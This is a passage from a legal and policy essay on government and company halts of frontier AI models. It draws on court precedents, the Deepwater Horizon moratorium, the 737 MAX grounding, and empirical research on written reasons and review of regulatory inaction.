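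SB 53 might not have helped the three, even if their account is entirely right. The statute protects disclosures to public authorities and to responsible people inside the company, and METR is neither. If developers and governments plan to rely on embedded evaluators, the law should protect an employee who answers an evaluator's questions, at least when the evaluator must keep the material confidential.

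### Private decisions and the conflict of interest

There are good reasons to leave a company free to halt its own model. It can stop a training run on a suspicion that would never satisfy a court, and it bears most of the cost of a needless pause. If every pause led to an inquiry or a lawsuit, staff would hesitate to pause and might write less down. Full publication can reveal weaknesses before engineers have fixed them. The companies stopped in 2026 without an order from any authority.

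The conflict of interest mainly affects decisions to continue. In the earlier calculation, with daily costs of $10 million for a wrongful halt and $190 million for wrongly waiting, halting was better above a 5 percent chance of danger. Suppose the developer bears the whole cost of a halt but expects to pay for only a twentieth of the harm, $9.5 million a day. Halting is then better for the developer only above 10/19.5, or about 51 percent. Between 5 and 51 percent, continuing is best for the developer but bad for everyone else. Fear of lawsuits, concern for its reputation and the consciences of its staff would narrow that gap, though nobody has measured by how much.

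Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for industry-wide standards. Investors do not always see a halt as harmful, however. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, although an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy.

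Motives are also hard to judge from outside. Amodei has written that Anthropic repeatedly gave up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see. A company short of processors could attribute to safety a pause it would have had to take anyway. Dated internal records could settle such questions, but only if someone independent were allowed to read them.

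The public record is also lopsided because companies announce halts but seldom announce that they considered one and carried on. Published pauses are therefore a poor basis for judging developers. A law could let companies stop whenever they like, and require an independent evaluator to read their reasons only when they continue or restart after a model has crossed their own published threshold. Under such a law, the evaluator in August 2026 would have spent little time on the large run that OpenAI had put on hold, and would have focused on the Astra training, which OpenAI had decided was safe enough to continue.

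## Quashing, reissuing and lifting a halt

A developer that wins in court cannot always resume training or deployment. The court may leave the halt in force while the regulator improves its reasons, or the regulator may impose the same halt again with better reasons. Many halts end without a judgment, because the regulator decides that the danger has passed or that the developer has fixed the problem.

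### What a court can do with the order

| Result | Does the halt continue? | What the regulator can do next |
|---|---|---|
| The court upholds the order | Yes | Enforce it until it expires or the developer meets the resumption condition |
| The court annuls the order | No, unless the court delays the effect of its ruling | Drop the matter or make a new decision |
| The court sends the order back without annulling it | Yes | Supply the missing reasons or procedure |
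| The court narrows the order | Only the part that the court accepts | Enforce that part, or justify the rest in a new decision |

Courts in the United States ordinarily annul an agency's action if it is unlawful, a remedy American lawyers call vacatur and English lawyers call quashing. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) explains that in some circumstances lower courts may instead send an order back to the agency without annulling it, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on the practice.

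The usual test comes from *Allied-Signal*, a 1993 D.C. Circuit decision. A court considers how serious the order's defects are, including how much doubt they raise about whether the agency chose correctly, and how disruptive it would be to lift an order that the agency may soon restore. According to *Remand Without Vacatur in a Changing Environment*, a Yale Law Journal article, at least nine other federal appeals courts have sent orders back to agencies without lifting them.

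Express findings can therefore help a regulator even when its order is defective. Suppose the Model M regulator documented the danger thoroughly but never explained why the halt should last 30 days when the repairs take ten. A judge would have little doubt that some halt was necessary and would probably leave the order in force. If the order contained only boilerplate, the judge could not tell whether the regulator had chosen correctly and would be more likely to annul it. Federal Tax Procedure's *DC District Court Vacates IRS Notice* (2026) describes a similar ruling, in which the court annulled a tax notice because its poor reasoning indicated that officials had not fully considered the relevant interests and alternatives.

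Leaving a defective halt in force gives the regulator little reason to hurry. A court can reduce this problem by annulling the order from a future date, as the EU court did in the first *Kadi* judgment. The D.C. Circuit took a less strict approach to a defective transport-security rule, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. Because of the security risks, the court postponed the effect of its ruling until the agency adopted a new rule or reported that it didn't need one. A fixed date is safer for a developer because the halt ends on that date if the regulator hasn't fixed it.

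English courts must usually refuse a remedy if the outcome would very likely have been much the same without the regulator's error. A developer there could therefore prove that the regulator had acted unlawfully and still have to keep its model offline.

### The same decision with better reasons

When a court annuls an order because the regulator's reasons were poor, the regulator can usually try again. After the Supreme Court rejected the Securities and Exchange Commission's reasoning in *Chenery* in 1943, the managers asked for stock in the reorganized company on the same terms as other preferred shareholders. The Commission refused in February 1945. Nobody had presented new evidence, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*.

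This time the Commission relied on its own experience. It explained that managers draw up the reorganization plan and control the company's accounts and dividends, so they could encourage other shareholders to sell cheaply while buying shares themselves. The appeals court thought the 1943 ruling prevented the Commission from reaching the same result, but in 1947 the Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the Commission's first error gave the managers "no vested right" to the stock, and that the Commission had to "deal with the problem afresh." Justice Robert Jackson dissented, objecting that the Court was upholding the same order it had recently held invalid.

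An agency in this position can explain its old decision more fully or make a new one. The outcome of *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020) depended on that choice. In 2017 the department ended DACA, a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. A district court found the explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to issue a new decision with fuller reasons. Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen instead left her predecessor's decision in place and wrote a memo defending it, partly on new policy grounds.

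The Supreme Court held that because Nielsen had not made a new decision, she could rely only on the original reasons. The government called this an empty formality, since she could have put the same arguments in a new order. The difference would matter for an AI halt. A regulator that makes a new order can use tests run after the first order, but it must show that the danger still exists, and the developer may have repaired the system by then.

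The department also lost because it had not considered ending work permits and other benefits while still protecting people from deportation. It also had not considered the people who had planned their lives around the program. The Court suggested the department might have let some of them finish a degree or a course of medical treatment. A regulator withdrawing a widely used model should likewise consider whether hospitals and other dependent users need more time, though it may decide the danger is too great to give them any.

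All parties in *Regents* agreed that the department had the power to end DACA, but it had still not completed a valid new termination when the administration changed in January 2021. Losing on procedure can therefore be decisive if the authority runs out of time to issue a new order.

### The deepwater-drilling moratorium

After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers on April 20, 2010, the Interior Department published a safety report that recommended a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. The department wrote in the report that seven outside experts had reviewed its recommendations, but five had never agreed to the halt. The draft they saw proposed stopping only exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water. The final moratorium covered new wells in more than 500 feet, including 33 that companies were already drilling.

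Hornbeck, which runs supply vessels for the rigs, sued with others on June 7. Judge Martin Feldman of the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium on June 22 in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010). He found that the report never mentioned the 500-foot line and did not analyze the danger from the 33 rigs, most of which had passed a government inspection since the explosion. He asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had also not considered suspending individual rigs until each met the new safety rules.

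Salazar announced the same day that he would issue another order. Six days later, an official repeated this to people from the industry, and one of them took it as a signal not to spend money on restarting. On July 12, 20 days after the companies won, Salazar replaced the moratorium with one that was the same "in scope and substance" but had fuller reasons and more evidence, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013).

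Interior cited 618 new documents in support of the second order. Feldman doubted that they reflected real deliberation, because nearly everything in the order had been available to Salazar in May. But the lawsuit concerned the first moratorium, so he never ruled on whether the new reasons were adequate. Salazar lifted the second moratorium on October 12, a few weeks early.

In February 2011, Feldman held the government in contempt for what he called its "defiance," as JURIST's *Federal judge finds US government in contempt for drilling moratorium* (2011) reported. He later awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal fees and costs. The Fifth Circuit reversed the contempt finding by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Feldman's injunction had barred Interior from enforcing the May order because Interior had failed to explain it, and did not prohibit a new moratorium, even an identical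 one. It added that the case would have been very different if he had found Interior lacked the power to impose a moratorium. Judge Jennifer Elrod warned in dissent that the ruling might encourage others to find creative ways around court orders. In December 2013, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Jewell*.

A developer that wins an injunction should therefore pay close attention to its wording. It could ask the judge to require the regulator to give notice, or return to court, before imposing a similar halt.

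### Halting every model above a size threshold

Suppose one very large model attacks a company's network, and a regulator responds by halting every training run that uses more than 10^26 computing operations. Feldman's ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts, but it suggests two weaknesses in such an order.

The regulator would have to justify its threshold, since computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Interior might have been able to defend its 500-foot line on the grounds that rigs in deeper water have to float, while shallow-water rigs keep their blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency, at the surface. Interior had this information in its files but did not use it to explain the line when it ordered the halt. If an AI regulator has tests showing that dangerous hacking ability is common above its threshold and rare below it, it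 should put those results in the order.

It would also need evidence about the other models. If it had tested five of the twelve above the threshold and four had failed, it could halt those four, exempt the one that passed, and halt the remaining seven only until each passed the same test. This resembles the rig-by-rig approach that Salazar did not consider. A broader halt would be easier to defend if the danger came from something all twelve shared, such as a flaw in the software that isolates them from the internet.

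If one developer gets a halt annulled in court, its competitors might not benefit. Traditionally, annulment removes an order for everyone. But in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited injunctions that protect people who have not sued, and left open whether annulment should have similar limits. A post on Notice & Comment argues that it usually should. On that view, the developer's rivals could remain under the same defective halt until they brought their own cases.

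### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators did ground every Boeing 737 MAX after two of them crashed, and they had a good answer to Feldman's question because the aircraft shared a nearly identical design. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after takeoff on March 10, 2019, killing 157.

China grounded the aircraft the next day. The EU's regulator halted flights from 19:00 UTC on March 12 (EASA, *Suspension of Flight Operations*, 2019). The FAA acted on March 13, after regulators in dozens of countries, including Canada, had done so (Axios, *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft*, 2019). The President announced the decision, which reversed the FAA's earlier support for the aircraft (Reints, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*, 2019). Boeing recommended the grounding that day while expressing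 "full confidence" in the aircraft's safety, according to Business Jet Traveler.

In its emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the FAA cited new evidence as its reason for the change, although the sequence could suggest that it gave in to pressure. That day, investigators had obtained new information from the Ethiopian wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after takeoff. Together with refined satellite tracking of the aircraft's path, this showed similarities to the Lion Air crash. The FAA found only a "possibility of a shared cause," and later confirmed that there was one. China and the EU had acted before this evidence emerged. No MAX crashed while the FAA waited, so the outcome does not show which regulators had judged the risk better.

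The order let operators fly without passengers for storage, repairs and testing, and let Boeing fly aircraft to support approval of design changes. An AI halt needs a similar exception, because a developer must run the model to show that a repair works. The weakest part of the order was its condition for resuming flights, which said the FAA would lift the ban when it decided the ban was no longer needed to address the emergency. The law required the FAA to begin a proceeding on the emergency immediately but set no deadline for finishing it. The agency proposed a list of repairs almost 17 months after the order.

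By then it was clear that a false reading from one sensor could make the flight-control software push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new software that compares readings from two sensors, shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, and lets pilots control the aircraft's pitch with the control column alone. Airlines also had to separate certain wiring, test the sensors and make a check flight with each aircraft. Pilots needed new simulator training.

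The FAA decided whether these repairs were sufficient, although it had also approved the original design. A board of experts who had not worked on that approval, including some from NASA and the Air Force, reviewed the redesign. The board was satisfied that Boeing and the FAA had resolved every problem it considered essential to fix before the aircraft returned to service. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and the EU joined the FAA in evaluating the pilot procedures and training.

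The public sent about 230 comments. Some, including those from families of the Ethiopian victims, questioned whether to keep the software. The FAA replied that the software improved handling at steep angles and that pilots could land safely if it stopped working.

The grounding ended in stages, as the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) explains. On November 18, 2020, the agency lifted it for newly certified aircraft and for foreign aircraft whose home regulators required the new design or something equally safe. Two days later it lifted the grounding for the existing US fleet, but each aircraft still needed its repairs before it could fly.

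### Resumption conditions for a repaired model

The evidence needed to restart an AI system depends on the repair. If the developer adds a filter, the underlying model stays the same, so the regulator can concentrate on whether people can get around the filter. It should test both the known bypass and variations on it. Retraining changes the model's weights, which makes all earlier test results out of date. The regulator should then repeat every test, including those the model passed, using new tasks in case the developer trained the model on the old ones.

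A resumption condition also has to specify how strong the evidence for a pass must be. Suppose the developer retrains Model M to reduce its hacking ability, and the regulator requires a success rate below its 20 percent threshold. Seven successes in 40 attempts would be 17.5 percent, but by the method used earlier, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 32 percent. The whole plausible range would fall below 20 percent only if the model succeeded no more than three times. The developer needs to know before it starts retraining whether seven successes would pass.

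The condition should also name who will certify that it has been met. At least some of the reviewers should have had no part in approving the original release, as with the 737 MAX. A laboratory has a reason to please a developer that chooses and pays it, so the regulator could choose the laboratory and make the developer pay. The regulator should have to accept or reject the results by a deadline and give written reasons for a rejection. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, the government had not published any test that the model had to pass.

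If customers hold their own copies of a model, each copy needs the repair, much as each aircraft did, and the developer may not know where all the copies are.

### Compensation and losses that remain

A developer that proves a halt was unlawful will often recover nothing for the time its model was offline. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act does not provide damages, and the statute that allows negligence suits against the federal government exempts many policy decisions. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but temporary restrictions often don't count as a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

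EU institutions must compensate a company for damage caused by a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects it. Giving inadequate reasons does not meet that test on its own. In 2001 the European Commission blocked Schneider Electric's takeover of a competitor without giving Schneider a proper chance to answer one of the objections. Schneider won in court and claimed about €1.7 billion in damages, but in 2009 the Court of Justice let it recover only some of the costs of the repeated merger review.

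English law gives no general right to damages for an unlawful official decision, though a company can sometimes claim them for a breach of its human rights. Bank Mellat sued the UK Treasury for damages after winning its case, and they settled in 2019 on confidential terms.

Even generous compensation would miss some losses. In the drilling case, the Eastern District of Louisiana pointed to lost contracts and to rigs moving to other parts of the world, which a later ruling could not easily reverse. AI customers can switch suppliers much faster than drilling companies can move rigs overseas. If a model earns $10 million a day, a wrongful halt lasts 20 days, and a tenth of the revenue never returns, the developer loses $200 million during the halt and another $365 million over the following year. A court would also struggle to tell which customers left because of the halt and which would have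 left anyway. Users whose work stopped, such as a clinic that had to postpone appointments, may have no claim against anyone.

A regulator that had to compensate developers for every halt that proved unnecessary would soon stop issuing orders. In the earlier calculation, a regulator could reasonably halt a system at a 5 percent chance of danger, although 19 of 20 such halts would stop a safe one. If each halt lasted 30 days and cost the developer $10 million a day, the regulator would owe $5.7 billion for the 19 false alarms, and its budget would gain nothing from the disaster it prevented in the other case. Compensating only for halts that were unreasonable on the evidence available at the time would avoid this, but blameless developers would then bear the cost of protecting everyone else. A legislature could split that cost by paying developers a fixed daily sum once a halt had lasted several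 weeks without confirmation of the danger, which would also give the regulator a reason to finish its tests.

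## Whether a duty to give reasons improves the decision

Courts can use written reasons to catch a bad halt order. A duty to write them might also lead officials to issue fewer bad orders. Nobody has tested this for AI halt orders, but researchers have tested similar duties on judges, contracting officers and volunteers in laboratories. Writing reasons seems to help most when people do it before they decide. But the duty usually applies to halt orders and not to inaction, so it may also discourage officials from stopping systems they should stop.

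### Judges who write before they decide

Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tested whether writing reasons makes judges less likely to punish someone they dislike. The 145 participants, all serving judges in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, read about a woman who chased three robbers in her car and hit their motorcycle, fatally injuring one of them. They had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defense or committed manslaughter, and choose a sentence. Liu told about half of them that the woman was a corrupt official and that the stolen money was a bribe, facts that were legally irrelevant to the charge.

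| Procedure | Average sentence, told of the bribe | Average sentence, not told | Gap | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 1.30 years | 206 seconds |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 0.34 years | 322 seconds |
| Wait one minute first | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 0.33 years | 284 seconds |

Writing reasons first cut the gap by about three-quarters, and a one-minute pause cut it by about as much. But each of the six groups had only about 24 judges. The reduction from writing was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, looser than the usual 5 percent, and the reduction from the pause narrowly missed even that level.

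Liu also gave the judges a theft case in which the extra fact was a recent theft conviction, which is grounds for a longer sentence under Chinese law. Judges who learned of it gave sentences roughly a year longer under all three procedures. Writing reasons therefore seems to reduce the influence of irrelevant facts without making judges ignore relevant ones.

In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018), Liu also tested what happens when judges delegate the writing of their reasons, as many American judges do to their law clerks, and found that delegation reinforced the bias. In the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, a subordinate finished the risk memo after Hegseth had announced the result. If Liu's results carry over, writing that memo probably did little to improve Hegseth's decision.

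Judges can also write reasons that hide a bias. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) found that Chinese judges may use various legal techniques to justify decisions influenced by irrelevant facts. Language models could make this easier. Liu and Li (2024) argue that when a judge decides first and an AI system then drafts the reasoning, the draft may strengthen what the judge already believed, though their experiment with real judges gave mixed results. An official who plans to have a model draft a halt order should therefore personally write a short note of the reasons before deciding.

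The benefit may not depend on publication. In a separate experiment with 50 judges, Liu told some of them that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously, and this made no measurable difference. This is a mild form of publicity, so officials might still respond to a critical newspaper or a court.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that only some kinds of accountability improve thinking. It works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. People tend to shift toward the audience's views when they know them, and to look for ways to defend a choice they have already committed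 to.

The effect of accountability also depends on whether the audience judges how people reached a decision (process accountability) or how it turned out (outcome accountability). People who answer only for outcomes can become more attached to a failing plan, because abandoning it means admitting a mistake. Outcome accountability is especially unsuitable for emergency halts, because an official who halted systems at the 5 percent threshold from the earlier example would look wrong 19 times out of 20, even if every halt was reasonable.

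In three experiments, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that process accountability improved judgment consistency in simple tasks, where each piece of information counts separately. The advantage disappeared in complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depends on the others. Halt decisions are often complex in this way. For example, a model's hacking ability matters much more if its isolation from the internet has failed. A duty to discuss each factor might help an official read every test correctly without helping the official combine the results.

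Advertising staff in a simulated meeting, described in *Do the Right Thing*, sometimes responded to accountability by emphasizing what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. An AI regulator may do the same if its minister openly favors or dislikes a developer.

### A natural experiment in government contracting

The best evidence from real officials comes from a US program that reserves some federal contracts for small firms with disadvantaged owners. Before 2011, officials could award these contracts without holding a competition or publishing reasons. A reform that year required them to get a justification approved and publish it if the contract was worth more than $20 million. The reform did not change when they had to hold a competition.

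The 2021 draft of Stiglitz's *Empty Reasons?* compared large and small contracts before and after the change, using 2,461 new contracts from 2007 to 2015. The duty increased the share of large contracts that officials opened to competition by 25 to 35 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. The draft also estimated an increase of about 50 points using contracts close to the $20 million line. That estimate is less reliable because sophisticated parties had arranged contracts to fall on one side of the line, as the published version (Stiglitz 2025) reports. The main finding, a substantial increase in competition, remains.

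The reform had side effects. In the draft, the number of large contracts fell by about half relative to small ones. The share of large contracts going to firms based around Washington rose by about 21 percentage points, and the share going to tribally owned firms fell by about 35. Stiglitz suggests that firms near Washington may have better access to lawyers who can deal with such requirements. Officials may also have been unable to honestly justify some of the lost contracts.

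More competition doesn't necessarily mean better purchases. Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, studied a different threshold in US procurement and found that closer scrutiny worsened contract performance and discouraged some purchases. The reform Stiglitz studied also required publication and a second official's approval, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from requiring written reasons.

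### What this means for a decision taken in hours

The judges who wrote reasons before deciding took about two minutes longer than those who decided directly. Even an official with an hour to act can spare two minutes. But Liu gave the judges all the facts, while a regulator facing a dangerous model has to find them, and writing carefully can't make up for a test that hasn't been run. The contracting officers also had far more time than a regulator would have in an emergency.

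Liu's experiment closely matches one risk in halt decisions, that officials will punish a company they dislike. It is less useful for the more common problem of not knowing how dangerous a model is. The evidence supports a modest rule for emergencies. Before deciding, the person who will sign the order should write down the danger, the evidence for and against it, and why a lesser measure would not be enough.

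### Delay, paperwork and ossification

Officials who expect a lawsuit may write for the judge instead of for themselves. They may answer every conceivable objection, commission tests they don't need, and avoid recording their doubts. If the reasons are published, even as a summary with no technical detail, criminals may learn that an attack is possible, or rival developers may learn which abilities are within reach. A confidential note would avoid this disclosure while keeping whatever benefit comes from writing the reasons down.

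The larger fear is that agencies will stop acting. American scholars use the term "ossification" for the claim that demands from courts, Congress and the White House have made rules so hard to issue that agencies delay or avoid them. Thomas McGarity made the best-known case for it in 1992. A common example is the road-safety agency NHTSA, which turned from writing safety standards to ordering recalls after courts rejected some of its early rules. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The human cost of regulatory ossification* describes agencies using informal procedures to avoid burdensome review. An AI regulator that found halt orders too hard to defend might similarly rely on private requests, like the one that delayed GPT-5.6.

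The statistics mostly fail to show a general slowdown:

- Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, compared the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1975 with those from 1976 to 1990, when ossification had supposedly set in. The department still issued many rules and did so relatively quickly.
- The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 environmental rules, which found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.
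- Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and concluded that the fears may be exaggerated.
- Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* puts the median time from first notice to final rule at 401 days, excluding litigation. Only 1.7 percent of rules took more than ten years.

Pierce disagrees in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, pointing to the many people with detailed knowledge of particular agencies who consider ossification a serious problem. Counting rules can also miss the problem, because a department can issue hundreds of routine rules on matters such as hunting seasons while abandoning the few that a powerful industry would fight. The drop in large contracts that Stiglitz reports fits Pierce's view better than the Yackees'.

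Neither side's evidence is very relevant to emergency halts. Rules usually need a period of public comment, which an order against one company does not. A 401-day wait may be acceptable for a new rule, but an order that took that long would be useless for stopping an attack. The general statistics are a good reason not to assume that any duty to give reasons will paralyze a regulator, but it could still paralyze an AI regulator with few evaluators and wealthy opponents.

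### Why inaction usually escapes review

A company can challenge an order to halt its system, but someone harmed because the regulator did not issue one usually has much less chance in court.

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners in Texas and Oklahoma asked the US Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a purpose for which the agency had never approved them. The agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that an agency has to choose how to use its limited staff, and that when it declines to act, it generally does not use its coercive power against anyone's liberty or property. Courts can review the decision if the statute sets guidelines for enforcement. The Court left open whether the presumption applies when an agency wrongly believes it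 lacks the power to act or abandons its responsibilities altogether.

Under *Heckler*, if a hospital asked a US regulator to halt a faulty AI system and the regulator refused, a court would probably not review the refusal. Congress can change this by statute, as it did for workers in imminent danger through the occupational safety law described earlier.

Courts are more willing to review a refusal to make a general rule. In 1999 several organizations petitioned the US environmental agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. It refused in 2003, saying it lacked the power and that regulation would be unwise anyway. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency. Courts defer heavily to agencies when reviewing such refusals, but the agency had to base its reasons on the statutory test, which was whether the gases endangered the public. It could not rely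 on foreign policy or on a preference for voluntary programs. If the science was too uncertain for a reasoned judgment, the agency had to say so.

Under the two rulings, a court could review an agency's answer to a petition for a rule covering all large AI models, but probably not its answer to a request to stop one dangerous model, although the second request is more urgent. Even the successful petition was slow to get a result, since the agency did not find that the gases endangered the public until December 2009.

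Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets courts rule that an EU institution has unlawfully failed to act. The complainant must first call on the institution to act and then wait two months. If the institution replies, even with a refusal, the claim normally ends, and the complainant has to challenge the refusal instead. The claim also requires a duty to act. The AI Act says that the Commission "may" request a model's withdrawal, so a victim would struggle to prove that the Commission had to do so. Article 265 does not cover national authorities.

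Anyone can complain to a national authority under Article 85 of the AI Act, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. Under EU data-protection law, by contrast, an authority must tell the complainant about the progress or outcome within three months, and the complainant can go to court if it doesn't. The AI Act's scientific panel can send the AI Office an alert about a dangerous general-purpose model, but Perez notes that it can't require anyone to act on its findings.

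A court can review a decision only if somebody sues. Wagner (2012) examined 90 US rules on toxic air pollution and found that courts had reviewed only 8 percent, despite evidence that many of the others might have served the public poorly.

### How the imbalance can discourage a halt

In the earlier calculation, daily costs of $10 million for a wrongful halt and $190 million for wrongly waiting put the threshold for halting at 5 percent. If an official counts the work and legal risk of defending a halt as another $20 million a day, that official's threshold rises to (10 + 20)/200, or 15 percent. If the official had to do the same work to defend a decision to wait, the extra cost would cancel out and the threshold would return to 5 percent.

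In Stiglitz's study, real officials responded to this kind of imbalance. They had to give reasons for only one of two choices, and many switched to the other. Congress wanted them to switch, but a duty that applies only to halt orders would push officials toward leaving systems running even when halting them would be safer.

Regulators can face more pressure to order a halt than to hold back. Critics of drug regulators have long argued that officials are too cautious about approving drugs, because the public can identify the victims of a harmful drug more easily than the patients who die waiting for a good one. A regulator that ignored a warning before an AI disaster would face similar blame. The pressure is weaker for fraud or biased scoring, where the harm is spread over many people who may never learn its cause. Perez's study includes many incidents that were not stopped, but often nobody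 had the authority to act, so these incidents do not prove that regulators were too timid.

There are good reasons to treat a decision to halt a system differently from a decision to leave it alone. A halt order uses state power against a particular company. A regulator also could not explain every decision to leave a system alone, because it makes such decisions constantly and without noticing. A duty to explain inaction therefore needs a triggering event.

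### Reasons for refusing to halt

Perez proposes such a trigger for the EU. If a deployer (an organization that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a bank or hospital) supplies credible evidence that a condition for stopping the system may have been met, the authority would have to evaluate the system under Article 79. The authority would then have to issue a reasoned decision on whether to restrict the system within a fixed period, though Perez does not say how long. The act currently sets a time limit for a company to correct a system, but none for an authority to decide.

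The evidence would also improve if deployers had access to the provider's records of how it tested the system, and if they reported serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time. Currently, they must tell the provider first.

Workload is an obvious objection. Suppose an authority receives 400 reports a year, spends half a day screening each, and spends ten days evaluating each of the 40 that seem credible. That takes 600 working days, or about three full-time staff. If people use language models to write ten times as many reports, and still only 40 are credible, the total rises to 2,400 days, or about eleven staff, most of whom would be screening weak reports.

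In *Automec II* (1992), an EU competition case, the court now called the General Court held that the European Commission can set priorities and need not investigate every complaint. It must still examine each complaint carefully and give reasons for any it rejects. An AI authority could likewise reject a weak report with a paragraph of reasons and save its evaluators' time for the others.

Some reports would be strategic. A deployer might file one to gain leverage in a price dispute or to blame the provider for the deployer's own misuse, and a competitor could file one to hinder a rival. The authority could require logs or test results and penalize knowingly false reports. But many deployers have an incentive not to report. A hospital that depends on a system may keep quiet because a halt would disrupt its work, so a report against its own interest deserves extra weight.

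A deadline could also make the authority clear a system before understanding the danger, and the provider might then advertise the decision as proof of safety. The authority should be able to answer that the evidence is still inconclusive, provided it names the missing test and the date by which it will decide. A court that found the authority had ignored the evidence could order a new decision without ordering a halt. Perez's proposal would still leave out people harmed by a system they do not operate, unless a deployer reported the problem for them.

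### Recording a decision to continue

Medicine has a well-established way of recording decisions not to stop. Many large clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, a group of doctors, statisticians and other experts independent of the people running the trial. The committee meets at planned points to review the results for each treatment, while the researchers and patients don't know who is receiving what. After each meeting, it recommends in writing that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.

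In 2002, the committee monitoring the Women's Health Initiative, a large US study, recommended stopping a trial of combined estrogen and progestin. The breast cancer results had crossed a limit set in advance, and the overall harms exceeded the benefits. The same committee let a parallel trial of estrogen alone continue.

Limits set in advance matter because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a treatment has no effect and a committee applies the usual 5 percent standard at five equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. Committees therefore often demand much stronger evidence early in a trial. An AI regulator that ran five independent tests on successive versions of a harmless model, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, would have a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm. It should decide beforehand how to treat a single failure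 among several passes.

The committees also record their reasons but don't publish them immediately. They usually tell the researchers only that the trial should continue as planned, because revealing early results could influence it, and they keep the detailed minutes confidential until the trial ends. A committee on AI training could similarly record why a worrying result did not justify a halt, while keeping any weakness the result revealed from attackers.

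The comparison has limits. A trial has a comparison group and outcomes the researchers chose in advance, while a model in training can develop an ability nobody thought to test. Monitoring committees usually only advise the sponsor, which often appoints and pays their members. An AI committee would need more independence to check a developer with a strong financial reason to continue. But it could adopt the fixed schedule, which would determine when a developer has to explain a decision to continue.
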